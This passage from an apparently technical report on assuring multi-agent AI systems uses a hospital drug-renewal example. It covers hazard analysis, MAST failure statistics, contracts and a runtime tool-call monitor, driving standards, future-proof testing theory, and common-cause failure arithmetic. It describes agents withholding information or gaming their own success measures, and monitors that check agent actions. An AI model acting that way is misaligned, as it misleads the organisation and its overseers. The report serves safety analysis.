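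The shortage now lasts indefinitely. If the shelf holds S doses, with S at or below 125, the ordering agent prescribes 0.8S and the restocking agent then stocks 1.25 × 0.8S, which is S. Each short delivery therefore lowers the supply permanently. Both rules are sensible, and either agent would pass a test alone. The two together might also pass a test that ran for a week with full deliveries.

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Kopeikin developed the method being tested. A second analysis of any system will probably find something new, whichever method the analysts use. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, argue that the safety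 of new kinds of human-machine teaming depends on a body of knowledge built on relevant, reproducible research. A fair trial of STPA-Teaming would have separate groups of analysts study the same system for the same number of hours, some using STPA-Teaming and others using STPA without the extension.

### Six failure modes to look for

Analysts can think of loss scenarios more easily if they know how systems of this kind tend to fail. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes six failure modes in systems where one organisation governs every agent. It illustrates each with an invented example, so analysts can use the list to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often each failure occurs.

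**Cascading reliability failures** start when an agent makes an unexpected mistake and others build on it. Suppose a forecasting agent in a manufacturing company misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A human colleague would probably have questioned the figure, but language-model agents typically accept what they receive and work from it, so the mistake gets more expensive at every step.

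In an **inter-agent communication failure**, one agent sends an accurate message and another misunderstands it. For example, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Reid and colleagues note that agents may also invent missing details, ignore one another or lose information as it passes along a chain. The same problems arise between agents and people. In a hospital, for example, "approved" could mean either that a doctor signed the draft or that a doctor checked the dose.

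Agents can also fail together without communicating. **Monoculture collapse** happens when agents run on the same or similar models and share a weakness. In one example, five fraud-detection agents all miss a new scheme because their common base model misclassifies one pattern of language, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. Using models from different companies helps only partly, since their training data and methods overlap.

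**Conformity bias** produces a similar false agreement, but the agents reach it by influencing one another. For example, an articulate agent on a consulting firm's planning panel pushes for a social-media campaign, and the others drop better options such as trade shows. Language models have a known tendency to be too agreeable, and each agent that gives way adds to the pressure on the rest. Conformity bias also occurs in voting if the agents can see each other's votes. Hiding the agents' answers from one another until they have all committed would reduce conformity, but it would not correct the blind spots that agents share in a monoculture.

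Another failure mode is a **deficient theory of mind**, in which an agent has a poor model of what others know, want or are about to do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old game consoles. The inventory agent places a huge order based on current prices, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Demand collapses just as the consoles arrive, because neither agent considered how the other would respond to the same forecast. The hospital's drug shortage arises in much the same way, but over weeks.

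**Mixed motive dynamics** arise when agents pursue competing goals. An agent may do well on its own measure of success while harming the organisation, for instance by doing less than its share or withholding information. This can happen even though one organisation set all the goals, because the measures only approximate what it wants. A restocking agent rewarded for reducing waste and an ordering agent rewarded for prescribing the best drug would have competing goals from the start.

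Reid and colleagues also relate the six kinds of failure to how a system is organised. A system that amounts to a single agent is exposed mainly to cascading reliability failures, while a group of autonomous agents with no central coordinator is highly exposed to all six.

### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Evidence on how often these hazards arise comes mainly from software agents working on set tasks, without people in the team. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, or full records of single runs, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They studied about 150 traces by hand and developed a classification of 14 failure modes, called MAST. The human annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model annotated the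 larger collection, and its kappa with the humans was 0.77.

About 44% of the failures were system design problems, such as agents repeating steps they had already completed. Another 32% were misalignment between agents, including failing to ask for clarification (6.8% of all failures) and drifting away from the task (7.4%). The remaining 24% were verification failures. Among those in which a check took place, the most common was an agent wrongly passing a faulty result (9.1%).

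MAST's categories don separate failures that come from interaction from all the others, so the 32% isn't their total share. When a checking agent approves another agent's bad work, the failure counts under verification, and the kidney case would probably go there too. MAST is more useful as a list of prompts than as a set of probabilities for a particular system, because the shares depend on the tasks, the frameworks and the models of the time.

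Work with newer models suggests some caution about the labels. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on Gemini-3-Flash and found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so repetition may be part of exploring a problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, found that different models fail in characteristic ways, and that language models used as judges may disagree about why a run failed even when given the same inputs and definitions. The list of labels is also incomplete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three coordination failures with MAST and found that one, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, fitted no single entry.

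The largest follow-up is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The team had groups of agents answer questions over several rounds, in which each agent could see the others' answers and revise its own. The tasks included medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the team classified the 3,211 failures that ran for more than one round.

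Failures to recover from or correct a mistake appeared in 94.9% of these failed runs, and failures of consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is high almost by definition, since a group that discusses a question for several rounds and still ends up wrong has failed to correct itself. The comparison with successful runs is more informative. Pitre and colleagues annotated 500 successful runs using a model that was not told the outcome, and 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed runs. But a wrong framing of the problem that persisted through the discussion appeared in 60% of failed runs and only 8% of successful ones.

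A loss scenario should therefore explain both the original mistake and why nobody corrected it. In the kidney case, the test result provided the correct information on Tuesday, but no control action depended on it.

Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the groups at a time. Increasing a group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. So the hospital might gain more by ensuring that the checking agent uses the latest kidney result than by adding agents to discuss the dose. The automatic labels matched human ones fairly well on 200 sampled failures. But the agents ran on open-weight models, some very small, and only had to agree on an answer, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to stronger agents that can act on records and order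 drugs.

### Cost, and what the analyst fails to imagine

In a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites in response to the usual complaint that STPA takes too long, two engineers working part-time for five months analysed the reliability of a service. If they worked half-time, that is five person-months. According to the published account, fixing the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first. That is a judgement made in hindsight, and one of the account's two authors also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Still, five person-months is a modest effort given the harm a serious accident can do, and the figure gives a hospital some idea of how much work to expect.

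Mylius also replies that analysts can start with the worst losses and reuse much of the model when the system changes. This saves less work than it might seem to, because analysing even one loss requires a detailed control structure. Most of the early work is interviewing people who know how the system runs in practice. In the hospital, that means nurses as well as vendors. Once the supplier's restocking agent joins, the hospital also needs the supplier to explain how the agent decides what to order.

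A more serious objection is that the results depend on the analysts' judgement. Two teams could produce different lists, and STPA doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate method where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. This is a reasonable defence of qualitative analysis, but it doesn't show that a particular team's list is complete. STPA's structure is a better answer to the objection, because analysts have to ask the same four questions about every control action and a reviewer can see what they skipped. After an ordinary brainstorming session, a reviewer can't tell whether the group dismissed a missing hazard or never considered it.

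The four questions only help with actions and links that are already in the model, however. If nobody noticed that the checking agent reads the ordering agent's notes, the later stages won't reveal what a misleading note could do, however careful the analysts are. So the method depends most on imagination at the beginning, when the inventory is built. Two people can build the inventory separately and compare results, and they can check it against actual permissions and logs as well as interviews. The six failure modes and MAST can prompt them to look for things they wouldn't have thought of.

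Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, since STPA divides it into small, traceable tasks. He also cites a warning that such uses should remain experimental until research shows that they are valid. A model might well be useful for going through the hospital's 3,125 combinations, which no person would do carefully. But if the same model also runs the ordering and checking agents, it may miss the hazards that they miss. It is safer to let the model propose hazards but never delete one that a person has written down.

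## Arguing from tested parts to a safe whole

Once the hospital has listed its hazards, it has to argue that the assembled system avoids them. Most of its evidence will come from vendors who tested their own products separately. Engineers in aviation and road transport have worked for years on when separate test results can validly be combined, and their answers are a good place to start.

### Modular certification

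Aviation authorities have traditionally certified an aeroplane as a whole. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) considers whether a supplier could certify a piece of software once and reuse the argument in several aircraft. Manufacturers were then moving from a separate computer for each function to shared computers, and they hoped to avoid repeating the whole argument for each aircraft.

Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, using Concorde's tyres as a counterexample. The normal interfaces between a tyre and the aircraft are the load on the wheels and the heat a hot tyre gives off once it is inside the wing. A tyre maker can test for both. But a disintegrating tyre can also penetrate the wing tanks, and this doesn't appear in any description of the normal interfaces. The hazard might not exist on a different aircraft, so someone has to examine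 the tyre on the aircraft that will use it.

He thought a narrower version could work for software components that share a computer on a given aircraft. Suppose one component controls the engine and another controls the thrust reverser. An engineer certifies each component using assumptions about the other, and then has to show that each one satisfies the assumptions made about it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

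Assume-guarantee reasoning had been used mainly to show that systems work. Certification must also show that they can't go badly wrong after a component has failed, so the assumptions must cover how components behave after a failure. Rushby therefore gives each component a normal guarantee and one or more weaker, abnormal ones, arranged in levels. If a component has a fault of a given severity and its neighbours keep their guarantees at that level or better, it must also keep its own at that level or better. This prevents a domino effect, in which one component's failure weakens a second component's guarantee, which then weakens the first one's further.

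For the hospital's checking agent, the normal guarantee might be that it screens every draft before the doctor sees it. A useful abnormal guarantee would be that any draft it fails to screen in time appears on the doctor's list as "unscreened". Without that label, the doctor would see the same blank space beside a draft whether the check had succeeded or an overloaded server had prevented it.

Rushby's approach also needs partitioning, meaning that a failed component can affect the others only by supplying bad data or doing its own job badly. The protection has to come from outside the component, because failed software may not respect a boundary. In the hospital, a database permission that stops the ordering agent from writing to the approval field provides partitioning, but an instruction in the agent's prompt does not, because the agent could fail to follow it.

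Rushby warns that this kind of reasoning is circular and can be unsound, as in the kidney case, where the doctor and the checking agent each relied on the other. One way to break the circle is to order the claims in time, so that each guarantee relies only on what others did earlier. Tuesday's signature then depends on Tuesday's screening, which depends on Monday's approval. An assessor reading the argument this way has to ask what changed after Monday, and will find the kidney result.

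Regulators were slow to accept modular arguments. In his later slides, *Compositional Certification*, Rushby noted that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed them, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

### Contracts between parts

A contract is the formal version of these assumptions and guarantees. It consists of an assumption A about a component's surroundings and a guarantee G about the component itself. The component meets its contract if G holds whenever A holds. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets. An engineer can analyse the whole system from the datasheets, and the result will hold for any components that match them.

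But under this definition, if assumption A is false, the component meets its contract whatever it does. A system can therefore cause harm even when every part meets its contract, so whoever assembles it has to show that each assumption holds. The kidney case can be written as the following contracts.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent | Someone screens every renewal | Renews the dose exactly as last approved |
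| Checking agent | An earlier approval means that a doctor verified the dose against current results | Flags any dose that is unsafe and unverified |
| Doctor | A draft without a flag is safe | Signs only drafts that are safe |

Each row looks correct on its own. To find the fault, the assessor checks whether a guarantee elsewhere in the table supports each assumption. No one guarantees that an approval stays valid when new results arrive, so the checking agent's assumption is unsupported.

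Software can enforce some contracts while an AI agent is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each tool call against written rules before it runs. A rule can depend on earlier events, such as "no refund without a previous approval". The monitor uses no language model and always gives the same verdict on the same sequence of calls. It also distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee, so the hospital would know whether to examine the checking agent or the record it was reading. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards, and far faster.

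ContrAgent could block a renewal if the record contained a kidney result newer than the last verification, since a program can compare two dates. It would have much more trouble with the ordering agent's note "dose confirmed", because the danger is how another agent interprets the words. Xiao and colleagues call their work only a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents.

Dewes and Dimitrova (2024) deal with the combination directly in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*. In their method, each agent has its own task, all agents share a safety constraint, and contracts cover how the agents coordinate. But someone must first write the tasks and the constraint in formal logic, which would be hard for a requirement such as "prescribe sensibly".

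A further problem is that language models can satisfy a contract only with some probability, as *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) explains. If each of five agents breaks its contract in at most 1% of cases when the others keep theirs, then one or more contracts will break in at most 5% of cases, even if the failures are not independent. A limit of 5% is far too high for drug doses.

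### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846 contribute

No one assembles the system of vehicles on a road, so drivers have to make assumptions about what strangers will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) states some of these assumptions mathematically. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the purpose of RSS as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions, and formulates the requirements on RSS rules as an assume-guarantee relationship.

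The simplest RSS rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate by up to a in that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most c. The rear car then needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which counts in the rear car's favour.

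The value of c matters a great deal. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car holds its speed for 0.9 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 18 m before braking and 40 m while braking, for a total of 58 m.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car in front | Distance the front car takes to stop | Gap the rear car needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 18 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 33 m |
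| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 38 m |
| Stops instantly | 0 m | 58 m |

If the front car brakes harder than the rear car's developer assumed, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Assuming the worst would avoid this, but then every car would have to treat the one in front as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the assumed values. They prove that there will be no accidents if everyone then keeps to the assumptions and responds properly.

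The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the assumptions that developers of automated cars have to consider. IEEE (2022) outlined it in a set of slides before it was published. The standard names the properties of other road users' motion that need a limit in each of several driving scenarios, such as following another vehicle or approaching a pedestrian who is crossing. The limits should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, meaning behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

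The slides show the limits as symbols without numbers. Choosing the numbers is hard. For example, a table of pedestrian speeds in the same slides includes an average of 1.5 m/s for walking and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits for four scenarios from traffic recordings. But for one case, the slides cite a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². IEEE has since published IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice that includes guidance on choosing values.

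The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, states that the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the standard specifies what other road users may do, but not what pedestrians and drivers can reasonably expect of the automated car, which they also need to know.

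Two carmakers could therefore both follow IEEE 2846 yet choose incompatible limits. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) note in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that the standard prescribes neither a conformity assessment procedure nor how the automated car itself should behave. They ask what a regulator could test if developers keep their designs secret and never test against one another.

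### Points in a plane

Li and colleagues start with an abstract example in which the agents are points on a flat surface. A group of points is safe if no two are more than a set distance apart, say 10 m. A regulator publishes one point as a reference agent (a "seed" agent in the paper), against which developers test their own. Each developer then places a point, knowing only where the reference is.

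One developer places a point 10 m east of the reference, and another places one 10 m west. Each point is safe with the reference, but the two are 20 m apart and so unsafe with each other.

The regulator therefore needs a stricter requirement. An agent is future-proof if it can be added to any safe group that includes the reference agents without making that group unsafe. With a single reference point, only that point is future-proof. A point 1 m to the east fails, because someone else might choose the point 10 m to the west, and the two would be 11 m apart.

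Now suppose the regulator adds a second reference point 10 m from the first. Fewer places pass the simple test, because a new point must be within 10 m of both references. But this also rules out some possible newcomers, so more places are future-proof. The point halfway between the references is now one of them, because every place within 10 m of both references is at most 8.7 m from it. If the regulator keeps adding well-chosen points, eventually every place that passes the simple test is also future-proof.

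### The general theory

To apply this idea to other systems, Li and colleagues define an arena, which has four parts:

- every agent that could take part;
- every outcome that someone could observe;
- a rule, such as a simulator, that gives the outcomes for any group of agents;
- the outcomes that are unacceptable.

A set of agents is compatible if every possible arrangement of its members has only acceptable outcomes. An arrangement is an ordered list that can vary in length and include several copies of the same agent. Any subset of a compatible set is also compatible. The reference agents must form a compatible set.

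A compatible set is maximal if no other agent can join it without making it incompatible. Several maximal sets usually contain the same reference agents, and each amounts to a convention, like driving on the left or on the right. An agent passes with the references if and only if it belongs to at least one of these sets, so two agents that pass may follow different conventions.

Li and colleagues define the closure of the references as the set of agents that belong to every maximal set containing the references. Their main theorem is that these are exactly the future-proof agents. Any compatible group that includes the references can grow into one of those maximal sets. If an agent is in the closure, that maximal set already contains it, so the agent can safely join the group. Conversely, a future-proof agent can safely join any of those maximal sets. Since nothing new can join a maximal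 set, the agent must already be a member.

This also explains why adding reference agents helps. A new reference agent rules out the maximal sets that don't contain it, and the remaining sets have at least as much in common as all the sets did before.

However, developers can only run trials with the reference agents. If two agents give identical results in every such trial, a test based on these trials must pass both or fail both. When one of the two is not future-proof, a reliable test must fail both, even though the other would have been safe. Li and colleagues call these wrongly rejected agents the testing loss. The loss depends on which reference agents the regulator chooses and how much detail the trials record.

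### Two cars that pass separately and collide together

Li and colleagues apply the theory to a line of cars in a single lane. In an example made for this report using their model, all the cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and each starts to brake some time after the car in front does.

| Car | Reaction time | Braking | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
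| Reference | 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 4 m | 40 m | 44 m |
| A | 0.9 s | 5 m/s² | 18 m | 40 m | 58 m |
| B | 0.9 s | 8 m/s² | 18 m | 25 m | 43 m |

A following car must stop within the 20 m gap plus the braking distance of the car in front. This distance is 60 m behind the reference car or A, but only 45 m behind B.

| Following car | Car in front | Space available | Space needed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
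| A | Reference | 60 m | 58 m | 2 m |
| Reference | A | 60 m | 44 m | 16 m |
| B | Reference | 60 m | 43 m | 17 m |
| Reference | B | 45 m | 44 m | 1 m |
| A | B | 45 m | 58 m | collision |

A and B each pass with the reference car in both positions, and each can also follow a copy of itself with 2 m to spare. But A needs a gap of 58 m behind B and has only 45 m, so it hits B, which has already stopped, at about 11 m/s (40 km/h). Neither car is defective. B is dangerous to have in front because it stops in a shorter distance than the reference car.

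A better test would measure the gap left between the cars, not only whether they collide. Suppose no car can brake harder than 8 m/s². Under Li and colleagues' formula, a new car is then future-proof with this reference if it brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and needs no more than 45 m to stop. A developer can establish this by testing the new car only against the reference car. The reference must have at least 16 m left when it follows the new car, and the new car must have at least 15 m left when it follows the reference. B fails because the reference has only 1 m left when following it, and A fails because it has only 2 m left when following the reference.

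The regulator could instead add one of the two cars to the references. With B as a second reference, future-proof cars may brake at up to 8 m/s² but must stop within 45 m. With A, they may take up to 58 m to stop but can't brake harder than 5 m/s². Either convention is workable, but no convention can include both A and B. A regulator using RSS makes the same choice when deciding how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake.

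### Two hundred and fifty-six warehouse robots

In the second case study, robots deliver goods in a simulated warehouse laid out as a grid. They plan their routes the same way and differ only in when they yield. Each robot watches some of the eight cells around it and stops if another working robot is in one of them. A design can include or leave out each cell, so there are 2⁸ = 256 designs. Li and colleagues simulated 360 delivery tasks on three maps, with four to six robots at a time. Collisions and failures to finish within a generous time limit were both unacceptable.

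Only 38 of the 256 designs were compatible with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 gave way to the left, 16 to the right, and four to both sides. The 38 designs formed 96 maximal compatible sets, most of them pairs and none with more than five members. A warehouse that admitted every robot that worked well with its own copies would very probably have trouble.

The choice of reference robots greatly affected which designs were future-proof. When one robot from the set of five was the only reference, no other design was future-proof. Adding a second robot from the set made only those two future-proof, but adding a different one instead made all five future-proof.

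The simulation also shows that a pass-or-fail record can leave out important information. Every robot that passes with the references produces the same record of no collision and no delay. If the references belong to more than one maximal set, a reliable test based on that record has to reject every robot. To avoid this, the regulator would have to record more, such as each robot's full path, or choose references that settle which side robots give way to.

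The exact counts apply to these maps and tasks. The robots also wait for a random time when they give way, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could change which designs count as compatible. But they state that a robot that gives way to the left will unavoidably collide with one that gives way to the right, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on chance. The number of trials needed to support a claim of compatibility is a separate question of test design.

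### Agents that nobody can list

Li and colleagues mention language-model agents as a reason for their work, but neither case study includes one. Two numbers completely describe a car in their braking example, but a short list of numbers can't describe the hospital's ordering agent, because its drafts depend on the wording of a record, the notes of other agents and whatever it has stored in memory. After a month on the ward, it may no longer behave like the copy the vendor tested.

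The theory can allow for some of this variation in an agent's behavior if the outcome rule includes every outcome above a chosen likelihood. But someone would have to estimate those likelihoods for every arrangement of agents, which would be very difficult for rare mistakes in drug doses.

There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about agents with powerful tools. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the harmless program never finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no general procedure can predict this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but doing so is still intractable in general.

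The paper's title overstates its result. Franco and Gershenson rule out a checker that works for every agent, but an engineer may still be able to prove something about a particular agent that has only a few simple tools. This is a good reason to give the ordering agent a fixed form for drafting prescriptions instead of the ability to write and run its own code.

They also find that agents which are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal proof of this, in which a forbidden result requires two abilities at once and each agent has only one of them. In the hazard analysis, for example, the ordering agent's text leaves the hospital in another agent's emails. According to the paper, models that connect abilities only in pairs can't represent this kind of dependency. RSS can handle other cars one at a time only because Shalev-Shwartz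 and colleagues carefully chose definitions that allow this, and a hospital can't assume that its own rules allow the same.

The order in which agents act can also matter. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of language models gave very different results when the order changed, and that early judgements spread through a group whether or not they were correct. The paper also claims that the pattern of interaction is the main determinant of safety. These failures do not establish that, because a checking agent without access to kidney results will miss the dose in any order. But the finding does support Li and colleagues' requirement that a compatible set be acceptable in every arrangement.

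The theory assumes a fixed list of possible agents, but in practice the list grows, as Li and colleagues note in their closing remarks. For a given set of references, adding agents can only reduce the number of existing agents that are future-proof. In the braking example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.25 seconds needs 45 m to stop, so it is future-proof as long as no car can brake harder than 8 m/s². Then a manufacturer introduces a car that brakes at 8.3 m/s² and stops in 24.1 m. Behind this car, the reference car has 44.1 m to stop and needs 44 m, so the new car passes the test. The older car, though unchanged, needs 45 m and would hit the new one, so it is no longer future-proof.

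Adding reference agents can counteract this, but Li and colleagues leave how to choose them for future work. With AI agents, the list may grow in ways nobody can describe in advance, for instance when a vendor gives an agent a new tool. A certificate should therefore state which agents and abilities the assessor considered and on what date. Without that information, calling the certificate "future-proof" is misleading, even if agents already in use are never updated.

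People are even harder to fit into the theory. Since the references may represent agents that are already deployed, a regulator could include human behaviour among them, perhaps as recordings or simulated users. But people adapt to the agents around them. A recording made before the checking agent arrived might show the doctor reading every draft carefully. After several months of flags, the same doctor looks closely only at the flagged drafts. An ordering agent that was safe when tested with the recording may therefore not be safe with the doctor's new habits.

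The theory gives the hospital useful warnings about tests, but not a guarantee. Even if each vendor tests its agent with the same simulated doctor, the hospital still doesn't know that the agents are safe together. The hospital should settle its conventions, including what "approved" means, before testing. The trials should record what each agent relied on as well as whether the final dose was right.

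### Conditional certificates at run time

A system can check the partners it actually has instead of trying to cover every possible partner in advance. *Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this with conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. The survey *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) relates ConSerts to Rushby's later proposal to carry out part of certification while the system is running.

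The example is a tractor that pulls a round baler. The baler steers the tractor along a row of cut crop, controls its speed, and stops it to eject each bale. Products like this already existed, but only for fixed pairs of machines that their manufacturers had analysed together. There are too many combinations of tractors, balers and accessories to analyse them all.

With ConSerts, the baler's manufacturer analyses the hazards of the whole combination without knowing which tractor a farmer will use. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while someone is standing nearby. The manufacturer then writes guarantees that depend on two kinds of condition. Demands are properties that another machine's certificate has to guarantee, such as protection against unintended acceleration. Run-time evidence is information that the system can check while running, such as its position. In the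 example, the required level of protection is higher near houses, where bystanders are more likely, than in an empty field.

The baler has three levels of guarantee. The highest allows full automation, the middle one allows it only in certain areas, and the lowest always applies but rules out automatic steering and moving off from a standstill. When the farmer connects the machines, they evaluate their certificates to determine how much automation is available, starting with the devices that don't depend on any others and ending with the baler. The machines only check the conditions, because safety experts or an authorised body have already reviewed the argument behind each certificate.

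Something similar could work for the hospital's renewals.

| Guarantee | Conditions | What the ordering agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The checking agent is working, and no test result is newer than the last verification of the dose | Send the renewal to the doctor's ordinary list |
| Restricted | The checking agent is working, but a newer result exists | Send the renewal with the new result displayed and require the doctor to verify the dose |
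| Default | The checking agent is missing, or the evidence is incomplete | Prepare a draft that a pharmacist has to verify before the doctor sees it |

In the kidney case, Tuesday's result would have changed the renewal from full to restricted, and the doctor would have seen the result next to the dose.

ConSerts require more agreement between vendors than this table suggests. Schneider and colleagues state that an industry has to standardise the safety properties that appear in guarantees and demands, and the protocol for evaluating them. Agricultural manufacturers can define "unintended acceleration at a standstill" fairly precisely. The hospital's vendors would have to agree on what counts as verifying a dose, and their failure to agree on this caused the kidney case.

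Run-time evidence also has to be a yes-or-no answer. Software can confirm that the doctor opened the kidney result, but not that the doctor understood it. Schneider and colleagues list uncertainty and incomplete observation among their unsolved problems. They also plan to examine security, since an attack could make the system unsafe.

The certificates also cover only the hazards that somebody wrote conditions for. The drug shortage from the hazard analysis would continue even at the full guarantee level, because none of the conditions involves the stock list. One advantage of ConSerts over testing with reference agents is that they don't need a list of every agent that might exist. If a patient's own AI agent contacted the ordering agent, it would probably have no certificate, and the hospital could keep any renewal that agent requested at the default level.

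## Calculating how much protection an extra checker gives

Some of the hospital's conditional guarantees add another check when evidence is missing, such as a pharmacist who verifies a draft before the doctor sees it. The value of an extra check depends on how many harmful drafts it stops that the other checks would miss. Safety engineers often estimate this by multiplying failure rates. With the hospital's numbers, that estimate can be 40 times too low.

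### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose the ordering agent writes 1,000 drafts a day and 2% of them, or 20, are harmful. The checking agent misses 5% of the harmful drafts, or one a day on average, and flags the rest. The doctor rejects every flagged draft. Without the checking agent, the doctor misses 10% of harmful drafts. If the doctor also misses 10% of the harmful drafts that the agent misses, one harmful order gets through every ten days on average.

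Safety cases use this kind of calculation because rare failures are hard to observe directly. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need millions of trials. If two separate checks each fail once in a thousand uses, testers can measure each rate with several thousand trials and multiply the results.

However, the formula that always holds is slightly different:

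P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(doctor misses, given that the agent missed)

The doctor's ordinary miss rate can replace the last term only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to miss a draft when the agent has missed it.

Two checkers can fail together even if they never communicate, because some harmful drafts are harder to catch than others. Suppose 10% of harmful drafts are hard, and each checker misses 41% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. Each checker then misses 5% overall. Multiplying the two 5% rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.25%, but the true rate is about 1.7%, almost seven times as high.

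The table compares several possibilities for the hospital.

| Situation | Harmful drafts without a flag, per day | Share of these the doctor misses | Harmful orders per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking agent | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Agent and doctor fail independently | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Doctor misses half of what the agent missed | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Agent also shares the ordering agent's blind spots and misses 40% | 8 | 50% | 4 |

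Testing the agent and the doctor separately can't show whether 0.1 or 0.5 harmful orders a day get past both. A doctor with a 10% miss rate misses two of the 20 harmful drafts on average, and those two could include a tenth of the agent's misses or half of them. If the hospital knows only that the agent misses 5% and the doctor 10%, the number that get past both could be anywhere from zero to one a day.

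With shared blind spots, the hospital is worse off than it was without the checking agent. Four harmful orders a day can get through only if the doctor has become less careful, since a 10% miss rate would let through at most two. This is plausible because the doctor looks closely only at flagged drafts.

### The beta factor

IEC 61508 deals with shared failures in duplicated hardware by using a beta factor, written β. This is the fraction of one channel's dangerous failures that have a cause which disables the other channels too, such as an overheated cabinet that contains both. If each of two identical channels fails with probability p when needed, the probability that both fail is roughly

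βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose the hospital runs two copies of the checking agent, each of which misses 5% of harmful drafts, and β is 10%. About 0.7% of harmful drafts would get past both copies, 0.5% because of the common cause and about 0.2% by coincidence. If the copies failed independently, the joint rate would be 0.25%. A third copy would reduce the joint rate to about 0.51%, but no number of copies could reduce it below 0.5%. At that point, the hospital would gain more by removing the common cause than by adding another copy.

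Part 6 of the standard includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score factors such as how well the channels are separated, whether they use different technology and who maintains them. For hardware, the estimated β is usually no more than about 10%.

The hospital can't simply use the same checklist for its agents, because the method is meant for random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. A language model doesn't wear out, and if it misreads one record, it may well misread similar ones every time. The checklist also has no validated score for two models that were trained on much the same text. If the doctor misses half of what the checking agent misses, the equivalent β is close to 50%, far outside the usual range for hardware. The idea behind the factor is still useful, because engineers who use it have to state how much failure they expect the channels to share and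 explain why.

### Programs written separately

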